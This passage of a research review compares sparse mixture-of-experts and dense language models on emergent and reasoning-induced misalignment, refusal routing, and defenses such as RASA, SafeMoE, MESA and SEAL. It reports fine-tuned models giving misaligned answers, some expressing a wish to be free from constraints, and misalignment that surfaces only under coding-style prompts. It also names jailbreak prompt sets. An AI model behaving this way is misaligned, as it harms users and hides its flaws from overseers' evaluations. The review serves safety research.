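| Mixtral-8x7B (sparse) | +3.98 | +4.80 | +14.18 |
| Sparse average | −0.03 | +1.61 | +5.40 |

The sparse averages are lower on all three datasets, but this depends heavily on the Qwen pair, whose models are from different generations. Without that pair, the sparse models did worse on average on MATH401 and MATH500, and only about a point better on GSM8K.

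The expanded version replaces Qwen1.5-MoE with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much better match for Qwen3-4B. It also adds the OLMo pair and two datasets with long written reasoning, for a total of 20 comparisons. The sparse models' averages are again lower on the three standard datasets, but higher on both long-reasoning datasets. The sparse model did better in 10 of the 20 individual comparisons. Mixtral did worse than Mistral on all five datasets, so the other three sparse models did better in 10 of their 15 comparisons.

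Even the Mixtral result depends on how one measures the change. In the 2025 version, Mistral gave misaligned answers to 75.8 percent of the requests before any fine-tuning, and Mixtral to 34.6 percent, so Mistral had much less room to get worse. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, deal with this problem by dividing the rise by the room that was left:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}.$$

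For GSM8K, this ratio is 0.113 / 0.242 = 0.47 for Mistral and 0.142 / 0.654 = 0.22 for Mixtral. By this measure, Mixtral did better than Mistral on GSM8K and slightly better on MATH500, but worse on MATH401. Mixtral also remained safer after training on GSM8K, with a rate of about 49 percent, compared with 87 percent for Mistral.

### Is it the reasoning or the fine-tuning?

Almost any fine-tuning can undo some safety training. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Yan and colleagues made a control dataset that keeps the stories from GSM8K but replaces each mathematics question with one the model can answer by copying a word. For example, a question about how many clips Natalia sold in two months becomes a question about what she sold. The table shows how much the misalignment rate changed after training on each dataset, and the difference between the two changes.

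| Model | GSM8K | Copying control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B (dense) | +0.29 | −4.77 | 5.06 |
| OLMoE (sparse) | −0.42 | −4.39 | 3.97 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | +8.70 | −2.18 | 10.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (sparse) | −0.05 | −3.66 | 3.61 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini (dense) | +5.75 | −0.55 | 6.30 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (sparse) | 0.00 | −5.32 | 5.32 |
| Mistral-7B (dense) | +11.28 | +7.16 | 4.12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (sparse) | +16.64 | +13.31 | 3.33 |

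The difference is smaller for the sparse model in all four pairs, which supports the researchers' claim better than the raw changes do. Most of Mixtral's deterioration also seems to have come from fine-tuning itself, since training it to copy words did nearly as much damage as training it on mathematics.

However, three of the four pairs differ by about one point, or roughly three requests out of 300. The paper gives two figures for Mixtral's change after GSM8K, 16.64 here and 14.18 in its main results, and that discrepancy is more than twice the difference within any of those three pairs. Only the Qwen3 pair shows a clear difference, and its sparse model has over seven times as many total parameters as its dense one. In the OLMo pair, which is the closest in reasoning ability, training on GSM8K changed each model's rate by less than half a point.

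Dense models can also be unaffected by this kind of training. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five dense models on 10,000 long chain-of-thought examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. They counted a model as affected if it became less safe while its reasoning held up or improved. By that standard, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B were unaffected. In the two affected models, the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0 to 20.3 percent (Qwen2.5-3B) and from 13.3 to 25.3 percent (Qwen2.5-7B).

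If some dense models are unaffected, sparsity isn't needed to explain why a sparse model is unaffected. The 14B result also suggests one reason a larger, more capable model might look resistant whatever its architecture. However, the 32B Qwen3 model's behavior with reasoning on shows that size doesn't guarantee resistance.

### Do sparse models keep reasoning and safety apart?

Yan and colleagues propose that a sparse model can handle reasoning and refusal in different experts, so that strengthening one disturbs the other less. In the 2025 version, they gave models 300 mathematics problems and 300 harmful requests and listed the 100 neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) that each kind of text activated most often. In the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83.3 percent of layers had no neuron on both lists, while every layer of the dense Qwen3-4B had at least one.

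This comparison does not control for topic. A router may send mathematics and harmful requests to different experts because their topics differ, and mathematics and recipes might overlap just as little. A sparse layer also has many more neurons to choose from. Across all its experts, a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 98,000, compared with fewer than 10,000 in a layer of Qwen3-4B, so two lists of 100 neurons are less likely to overlap.

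The expanded version looks for a causal link, but only in dense models. The researchers identified neurons associated with refusal and set their activity to zero. Misalignment rates rose by an average of 13.3 points, and mathematics accuracy fell by 18.2. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons lowered misalignment by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3. Refusal and mathematics therefore seem to share neurons in these models.

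They then measured how much safety-related activity shrank during fine-tuning (*δ*<sub>safe</sub>) while mathematics-related activity grew (*δ*<sub>math</sub>), and combined the two:

$$\text{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}.$$

This score, the reciprocal activation shift, is high only if both changes are large. Its correlation with the rise in misalignment averaged 0.65 across four dense models, but ranged from 0.30 to 0.89. The researchers left the same analysis of sparse models to future work, so the claim that separate experts protect safety has still not been tested by intervening on those experts.

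Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that such a test should measure refusal as well as recognition of harmful requests. In the two affected Qwen2.5 models, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98 percent accuracy after fine-tuning, but the models no longer acted on that distinction. A sparse model might therefore keep its recognition of harmful requests in separate experts that fine-tuning leaves unchanged and still stop refusing those requests.

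### Fine-tuning on insecure code and bad medical advice

Emergent misalignment, by contrast, starts with bad training data. The best-known example is code with security holes that the model does not mention to the user.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reported that fine-tuning three models on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice produced less emergent misalignment in the sparser ones.

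| Model | Developer | Experts run per layer | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral | 2 of 8 | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 4 of 32 | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 8 of 128 | 93.75% |

Three models can fall into a given order by chance one time in six. These three also differ in developer, size and safety training. Mixtral dates from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so the least sparse model is also the oldest, and newer safety training could produce the same trend. The study includes no dense model, so it can't show whether sparse models as a group do better than dense ones. The result is a reason to train models that differ only in sparsity and repeat the test.

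At a hackathon in January 2026, a small team fine-tuned a sparser model of a different design on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, has about 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. As a control, the team fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of secure code instead. They did both once with LoRA and once by updating all the parameters, and saved 34 versions of the model during training. Each version answered 24 questions 50 times each, giving 1,200 answers.

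No version gave misaligned answers more than 0.6 percent of the time. The highest count was 7 out of 1,200, about halfway through LoRA training on insecure code, and it fell to 1 by the end. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in which researchers first found the effect, reached about 20 percent on a shorter set of questions. The only hint of a broader change was that 9 of 10,800 answers expressed a wish to be free from constraints, all 9 after full fine-tuning on insecure code.

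The experiment used a single random seed and had no matching dense model for comparison. A language model judged only 9 of the 35 sets of answers, which included the original model's, and the team checked the other 26 with keyword searches and by hand. Nemotron also differs from most sparse models in that many of its layers replace attention with Mamba, which carries information forward in a compressed running summary of the text.

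A dense model with a similar hybrid design changed just as little, which shows that a model doesn't need to be sparse to be almost unaffected by fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. The dense Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible outcome. They suspect its hybrid layers are the reason, because LoRA didn't update the components that move information between tokens in 48 of its 64 layers. That can't fully explain Nemotron's result, because Nemotron also changed little when the team updated every parameter.

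### When the standard questions miss the problem

A model can score low on the usual misalignment questions even if training has changed its behavior. Domingues and colleagues found that, after training on insecure code, their eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight most widely used questions, but discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the scale used in their broader test.

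Misbehavior can also depend on context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. With a system prompt about coding, which resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0 percent. The paper also found a similar effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, a sparse model.

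Nemotron's near-zero rates could hide something similar. Eight of its nine answers about escaping constraints came when the question asked for output in JSON, a data format that programmers use. Testing it with a coding prompt would take little work, and a rate that stayed below 1 percent would be much better evidence of resistance in a sparse model.

### Large sparse models can become misaligned

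The strongest evidence against a general protective effect comes from Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models with LoRA on 5,400 examples of code, once with insecure code and once with secure code, and repeated this with a second random seed for nearly all of them. Each model then gave three completions for each of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). The table gives the score after secure code minus the score after insecure code, so a positive number means the model was less aligned after insecure code.

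| Model | Kind | First seed | Second seed | Significant damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Sparse | +3.06 | +4.42 | Both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | Sparse | +1.02 | +1.21 | Both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | Sparse | +1.34 | +2.29 | One seed |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | +0.99 | +2.06 | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Sparse | +0.34 | +1.00 | One seed |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Sparse | +0.11 | +0.35 | Neither |
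| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Sparse | +0.29 | +0.24 | Neither |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | +0.33 | −0.37 | Neither |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | +0.22 | +0.18 | Neither |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | −0.28 | +0.28 | Neither |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Sparse | −1.46 | −0.48 | Neither |

The twelfth model, the dense Llama-3.1-8B, showed no effect in its only run. Both models with consistent damage are sparse, so sparsity does not prevent emergent misalignment. The small sparse models showed little or no misalignment, in line with the workshop study and the Nemotron experiment, but so did the small dense ones. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite earlier work that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in the dense Qwen3-32B, so a sparse model of about 30 billion parameters that passes this test does no better than its dense relative.

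Schreiber and Goldstein accept that small sparse models may be less vulnerable, but conclude from the two large sparse models that size matters more than architecture. Their data can't separate the effects of size and architecture, because every open model they tested above 70 billion parameters is sparse. They also measure size by total parameters, but by active parameters, DeepSeek-V3.1 (37 billion) and Qwen3-235B (22 billion) are both smaller than the dense 70-billion-parameter Llama models. GPT-OSS-120B, which has more total parameters than either Llama model, showed no significant effect.

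The type of training data mattered more than any of these factors. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned, whether sparse or dense. This is partly unsurprising, because several test sentences are about harm and human safety, which is close to what the models learned from the training data.

Training length also matters. In the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment appeared. The last safe step ranged from step 8 of 40 in DeepSeek-V3.1 to step 36 in its base version. Researchers who train a sparse and a dense model for the same number of steps could therefore stop one just before misalignment appears and the other well after, and mistake the difference for an effect of architecture.

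### The optimizer can matter more than the model

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on a batch of examples into changes to its weights. In a 2026 forum post about experiments with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reports that the choice of optimizer had a far larger effect on emergent misalignment than the choice of model. The main experiment combined four sizes of Qwen3 model, four optimizers, four datasets and two batch sizes, for 128 combinations. Misalignment rates differed sevenfold between optimizers, with Muon lowest and Lion highest. The rates still differed when the models had learned the training data equally well.

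Part of the reason seems to be the shape of the LoRA update. The product *BA* can change a model's internal activity in many directions or mostly in a few. The optimizers Adam, the usual choice, and Lion concentrate the change in a few directions, while Muon spreads it almost evenly. With an added penalty for concentrated updates, training on insecure code with Adam no longer produced any emergent misalignment, and the model learned almost as well. The explanation is incomplete, because the same penalty made misalignment worse with plain gradient descent, the simplest of the four optimizers.

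Another comparison covered 12 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. All the models above 1 billion parameters had roughly the same misalignment rate, with no consistent effect of size or family. The largest is presumably the sparse Qwen3-235B-A22B. If so, it behaved much like the dense models after the same training, though the post does not compare sparse and dense models directly.

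This conflicts with the strong effect of size that Schreiber and Goldstein found. Part of the reason may be that they used rules of thumb to set a different learning rate for each model. Jason found that the learning rate affects alignment by changing how closely a model fits its training data. If the rules made the largest models fit the insecure code more closely, those models would look more vulnerable because of their training, not their size. Domingues and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and also found no clear relation with size.

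The dense models differed greatly from one another. Ministral-3-14B moved by 0.565 on the study's scale, Qwen3-8B by 0.236 and Gemma-4-31B by 0.079. Part of Ministral's change may reflect lost ability, as its average score on three ability tests fell by 6.7 points. Because dense models alone vary this much, a gap between one sparse and one dense model is very little evidence about the effect of sparsity, especially if the models come from different developers.

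The same caution applies to the four pairs in *When Thinking Backfires*. All the models had the same LoRA settings, but those settings may not affect sparse and dense models equally. In a sparse model, each expert learns only from the tokens that reach it, so the same number of training steps may change its experts less than a dense model's single feed-forward network. A smaller rise in harmful answers could then mean that the sparse model learned less from the new data.

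## Can routing and expert specialization explain the differences?

Routing and expert specialization cannot yet explain how sparse and dense models differ in safety, partly because the best-matched pairs differ so little. Routing seems to depend mostly on the topic of a request, and refusal seems to depend on many experts and on attention. But safety training can change a sparse model's behavior partly through its router, which a dense model does not have.

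### What experts specialize in

Researchers have long disagreed about what experts specialize in. *The Expert Strikes Back* describes one camp that believes they handle broad subjects, such as coding or biology, and another that believes they handle surface features, such as grammar. The paper finds that experts are more specialized than either camp believes and perform precise operations, often within one subject. In its examples, experts in early layers handle prefixes, suffixes and word stems, while those in middle layers handle grammar, including linking words like "and", "or" and "that". Deeper experts retrieve subject knowledge, and those in the last layers enforce formatting. Each camp may therefore be right about different layers.

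Some experts also receive more routing weight in one language than in another. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared each expert's average routing weight on Hebrew and English text, and counted an expert as specialized if the relative difference exceeded 0.1. Before fine-tuning, 56.2 percent of the experts in a Qwen model were specialized, compared with only about a quarter of those in a Nemotron model. Because specialization varies this much, a finding about safety in one sparse model may not hold in another.

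None of these roles is specifically about safety. A request for a poison recipe would presumably pass through experts for word stems, grammar, chemistry and numbered lists, which leaves open where along the way the refusal arises.

### Three hypotheses

| Hypothesis | Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Few experts | A small set of experts produces most refusals | Changing that set affects refusals far more than changing other experts that run equally often |
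| Routing pattern | The router sends harmful requests along a path that leads to refusal | Restoring a model's old routing restores its old behavior, even if its experts have changed |
| Topic | The router responds to topic, and the experts for that topic also produce the refusal | Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic use nearly the same experts |

The hypotheses can be combined. For example, the router could send harmful requests to a few safety experts, which is roughly what *SAFEX* assumes. Fang's random-routing experiment can't distinguish between the hypotheses, because it disrupted far more than refusals.

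### Does a refusal take its own path?

The most direct test of the topic hypothesis comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. They measured how differently a model routes two texts with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of routing weights and *M* is their average, it is

$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

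The divergence is 0 when two texts are routed identically and 0.69 when they have no experts in common. If three experts get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on one text and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the other, the divergence is 0.07. The researchers also counted how many of the eight most-used experts in each layer the two texts shared.

One probe compared a model's routing on two supplied answers to the same harmful request, one a refusal and the other compliant. The control compared its routing on refusals of two different harmful requests.

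| Model | Divergence: refusal and compliance | Divergence: two refusals | Shared experts: refusal and compliance | Shared experts: two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.043 | 0.247 | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.014 | 0.349 | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.005 | 0.031 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

The model's routing differed little between refusing and complying, but differed more between requests. This is evidence against a separate path for refusals. The result is surprisingly strong, because refusals tend to repeat a few stock phrases and so should share more words with each other than with compliant answers. If early experts respond to word stems and endings, routing should be more similar between two refusals than it was.

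The measurements are also averages over a whole answer, which could hide a brief but decisive difference. When running fewer experts made Qwen1.5-MoE give harmful answers, most of those answers already differed from the originals at the first token. A router could send that one token to a different expert without noticeably changing the average.

In another probe, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to refuse in front of harmless coding and translation tasks. Adding the instruction produced a divergence of only 0.010 for coding and 0.035 for translation. Between coding and translation tasks that both had the instruction, the divergence was 0.338, and the number of shared experts fell to 2.93. But adding a short prefix changes the input less than replacing the entire task does, so routing would change more in the second case even if the router were equally sensitive to topic and refusal.

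The last probe comes closest to isolating harmful intent. The researchers rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar topic and sentence structure. For example, a question about stealing an identity became one about obtaining a legal identity. The average routing divergence within these pairs was 0.101, compared with 0.236 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.228 for random pairs of harmless ones. Changing the intent therefore moved the routing about 43 percent as far as changing the whole request, which is not negligible.

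The comparison rests on only seven pairs, and some of them change the topic as well as the intent. For example, one replaces deceiving a boss with getting a good job. A control would change just as many words but keep the intent the same, for example by asking how to steal a car instead of an identity. If that also changed the routing by about 0.10, intent would have no effect of its own. Without this control, the probes support the claim that topic affects routing more than intent does, but not the stronger claim that intent has no effect on routing.

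### How many experts does refusal involve?

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) looked for safety experts in Mixtral-8x7B by recording which experts were most active on harmful and harmless prompts. It also recorded which had the largest gradients, a measure of how strongly a small change in an expert would affect the model's output. By both measures, the two kinds of prompt shared most of their experts, and only a limited subset was clearly associated more with one kind.

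The experts with the largest gradients were mostly the same for harmful and harmless prompts and sat in late layers, while the most active experts differed more between the two kinds of prompts. Intervening on the experts selected by either measure changed some refusals but never completely shifted the model's behavior. The paper concludes that no small, fixed set of experts controls safety in Mixtral. That may be less true of newer models, because Mixtral has only eight experts per layer and each has to do many jobs.

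In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) asked how much of a model's refusal mechanism a single expert contains. Earlier work on dense models had found a refusal direction, a consistent difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts that strongly influences whether it refuses. Marbut and colleagues found such a direction in three mixture-of-experts models and compared its influence on refusals with that of directions taken from individual experts' outputs.

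The best single expert found anywhere in a model had, on average, 78 percent of the effect of the whole layer's direction. Among experts in the layer where the whole-layer direction worked best, the figure fell to 54 percent. If refusal came from one expert in that layer, the best expert overall should have been in that layer and had about the same effect as the whole-layer direction.

These percentages overstate the effect of single experts because they include harmful requests that the models would have answered anyway. OLMoE complied with 64 percent of the requests before any intervention, so an expert with no influence would have scored 71 percent by this measure. Subtracting each model's original compliance lowers the averages to about 73 and 45 percent, and shows that no single expert in the chosen layer of Mixtral had any effect.

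Part of the refusal mechanism seems to lie outside the experts. Directions from the experts in the chosen layer had 76 percent of the whole layer's effect when the models had no system prompt, but 46 percent with system prompts about safety. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts store the refusal habits a model learned in training, while attention brings in instructions from the system prompt. They did not test attention separately. If they are right, explaining safety by experts alone leaves out attention, which sparse and dense models share.

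Routing also poorly predicted which experts influenced refusal. The researchers ranked experts by how much more often the router chose them first for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The correlation between this ranking and an expert's estimated influence on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32. Experts that the router favored for harmful prompts had more influence than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-OSS-20B. An expert may respond to harmful subject matter without affecting whether the model refuses.

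Counting only the router's first choice also exaggerates specialization. GPT-OSS-20B runs four experts at a time, and the first has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When the researchers counted all four, much of the apparent concentration in a few "safety experts" disappeared.

Together, these studies count against a strong form of the few-experts hypothesis. Individual experts can strongly influence refusal, but different methods identify different experts, and no single expert accounts for all of the influence.

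### Safety training can work by rerouting

Which parts of a model produce refusals may depend on how safety training changed the model. In a dense model, such training can only change how the layers process a request, but in a sparse model it can also change which experts process it. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning often works by routing dangerous requests to experts that already respond safely, while leaving the other experts unchanged.

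They tested this on OLMoE. After fine-tuning all its parameters on refusals, they made the model process each adversarial prompt with the original model's routing, then let it write its answer normally. They compared this with RASA, their own training method. The table gives the share of harmless answers for three kinds of adversarial prompt.

| Adversarial prompts | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Same, with original routing | RASA | Same, with original routing |
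|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Restoring the original routing removed between 51 and 73 percent of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. This is the best evidence for the routing hypothesis, because the intervention changes only the routing and strongly affects refusals. But 27 to 49 percent of the improvement remained, so fine-tuning had also changed something other than the router.

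Rerouting away from unsafe experts may not fully explain the drop. Fine-tuning reduced the use of the experts that Liang and colleagues consider unsafe by only 15 to 18 percent, which seems too little to explain such a large gain in safety. The retrained experts may also have adapted to their new routing and worked badly with the old one. The RASA result does not rule this out, because RASA barely changes the model's routing, so restoring the original routing is a much smaller disturbance.

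RASA starts from pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim, one asked plainly and refused, the other disguised and answered. For each expert, it calculates

$$\Delta=P(\text{runs}\mid\text{disguised})-P(\text{runs}\mid\text{plain}).$$

An expert that runs on 30 percent of the disguised prompts and 10 percent of the plain ones scores 0.20. RASA alternates between training only the high-scoring experts to refuse, with the router frozen, and training the router to treat disguised prompts like plain ones, with the experts frozen. After this training on all three kinds of adversarial prompt, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless answers to 98 to 100 percent of them. Wrong refusals of harmless prompts rose from 17 to 24 percent in OLMoE and from 5 to 24 percent in the Qwen model, compared with 50 to 97 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

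Liang and colleagues present two further tests as evidence that the selected experts cause the improvement. Restoring those experts to their original state lowered OLMoE's share of harmless answers from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 0.92. But RASA had trained only the selected experts, so restoring most of the random ones undid little or no training. The test therefore shows where RASA put the new safety behavior, but gives little evidence about where safety behavior was located before. The reverse test, which copied the retrained experts into the original model with its original router, is more informative. It raised the share of harmless answers from 0.10 to 0.74, so the experts can produce most of the improvement without a new routing pattern.

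RASA also selected many experts. In each experiment, it chose 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, all in the first six of the model's 16 layers. That is 61 to 69 percent of the experts in those six layers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the method selects 10 to 15 percent of the experts per layer.

### Later fine-tuning can undo the routing

If safety training relies partly on routing, later fine-tuning could weaken refusals by changing that routing. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on either 5,500 harmless instructions or a mix of 5,000 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. The models' routing of harmful requests drifted away from the original as training went on, even with the harmless data. The further it drifted, the more harmful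 answers the models gave.

That correlation proves little on its own, because almost anything that grows during training will correlate with anything else that does. Kim and colleagues therefore also intervened. Their method, SafeMoE, periodically interrupts fine-tuning to reduce the difference between the old and new routing of 100 harmful requests. It measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where *P* is the original routing and *Q* is the new one:

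$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |

The models learned to summarize almost as well with SafeMoE as without it, and training took about 2 percent longer. SafeMoE also worked on five larger models fine-tuned on 500 purely harmful examples. With it, for example, 7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's answers were harmful, compared with 84 percent without it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share fell from 67 percent to 4 percent.

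These large effects are consistent with the routing hypothesis, but they may have another explanation. A router selects experts based on its input, which comes from all the layers below it, so training a model to keep its old routing may also preserve its old internal activity on harmful requests, including whatever makes it refuse. In OLMoE, the drift was largest in the upper layers, and constraining only the upper half worked about as well as constraining all of them. This would be expected if the method mainly protects the processing that leads up to those layers. Penalizing changes in internal activity directly, while leaving the routing free, would help tell the two explanations apart. The same penalty could be applied to a dense model.

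### Spreading safety over more experts

Two other training methods assume that the safety of sparse models is fragile because it depends on reaching the right experts. One of them, MESA (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), spreads safety over more experts. *MESA* reports that harmful requests use a narrower range of experts than general ones, and that disabling the experts most used for harmful requests usually reduced safety more than disabling random ones. It calls this "safety sparsity". The topic hypothesis could explain the narrow range just as well, because harmful requests cover fewer subjects than general ones. And the experts that harmful requests use most may be heavily used for all kinds of requests, so disabling them would impair any behavior.

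MESA trains experts that are fairly busy, but not the busiest. It ranks them by use from *f* = 0 for the busiest to *f* = 100 for the least used, and gives each a cost of

$$C(f)=\frac{1}{(f+a)(100-f)^2},$$

where *a* is 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The cheapest experts are then those at rank 20. The busiest cost 1.28 times as much, and those at rank 80 cost 6.4 times as much, because changing rarely used experts does more damage to other abilities. MESA combines these costs with the model's existing routing to choose which experts to train. It also trains the router to use them for harmful requests and to leave other requests alone.

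The table gives safety scores on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

| Training | WildJailbreak | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 56.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 16.2 |
| Router only | 60.2 | 52.9 |
| All experts, not the router | 83.0 | 8.3 |
| Chosen experts, not the router | 76.2 | 51.5 |
| MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 |

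Training only the router achieved about a third of MESA's safety gain, and training only the chosen experts about two thirds. A router can make a model safer by using its existing experts differently, but changing the experts helps more. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed a similar pattern on WildJailbreak, although training its router alone lowered its score on a second safety test from 88 to 78. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper reports two different results for the all-expert version and gives the Qwen model's GSM8K score as 31.2 in one place and 15.2 in another.

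*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) avoids the router by training only shared experts, which run on every token. It trains them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to favor the safe one, changing at most 0.25 percent of a model's parameters. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered before and after this training.

| Model | Plain requests | Adversarial prompts | After malicious fine-tuning |
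|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 |

Average ability fell by no more than 0.7 points. The gains on plain requests show that a sparse model can learn to refuse through a shared expert, which works much like a small dense network. The gains were generally less complete on adversarial prompts. After malicious fine-tuning, two of the four models still answered most harmful requests, and the other two answered nearly half. Routing may still play some part, because a change in a shared expert's output alters the input to later routers.

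Meng and colleagues also searched the original models for safety neurons, which respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Shared experts had 63 to 89 percent as many of these neurons per parameter as the other experts. This result may reflect the method more than the models. The method counts neurons whose response difference is more than two standard deviations above average, so if that average is taken within each expert, nearly every expert will have a few percent of such neurons.

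None of the four methods establishes which parts of released models produce safe behavior, but they show that training can place that behavior in several parts of a model. Two sparse models with the same refusal rate may therefore differ in how they produce refusals and in how easily later changes undo that behavior.

### Could separate experts contain the damage from bad data?

Specialization might also explain why some sparse models change little after narrow fine-tuning. On this view, training on insecure code mostly changes the experts that handle code. The model uses other experts to answer a question about a family argument, so its answer stays the same. A dense model has no separate experts, so the same training also affects its answers to unrelated questions.

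The usual explanation of how it would spread is superposition. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that stands for something, such as rude language or file access. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and strengthening one also strengthens its neighbors. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose this as the cause of emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning pushes the activity by an amount *α* along the direction *d*<sub>code</sub> for insecure code, another feature *j* changes by about

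$$\Delta f_j\approx\alpha\,\langle d_j,d_{\text{code}}\rangle.$$

If both directions have length one, the bracketed term is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. With a similarity of 0.21, moving 1 unit along the direction for insecure code would raise a harmful feature by 0.21.

The researchers identified the features most closely associated with insecure code, secure code and toxic language in five models. They then fine-tuned the models on each kind of code and counted misaligned answers.

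| Model | Similarity to toxic: insecure code | Similarity to toxic: secure code | Misaligned answers: insecure code | Misaligned answers: secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (dense) | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B (dense) | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 27B (dense) | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (dense) | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (sparse) | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

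In every model, the features for insecure code lie closer to the toxic features than the features for secure code do. Among the three Gemma models, the ones with higher similarity give more misaligned answers. This pattern does not hold across families. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest similarity but gives fewer misaligned answers than three of the other models, and the correlation over all five models is only about 0.03.

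GPT-OSS-20B is the only sparse model in the comparison, and its results don't suggest that sparsity protects against misalignment. Its similarity is close to Gemma 2 9B's, and it gave more misaligned answers. Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant damage in the same model after training on insecure code, which shows that such results depend heavily on the training and the questions.

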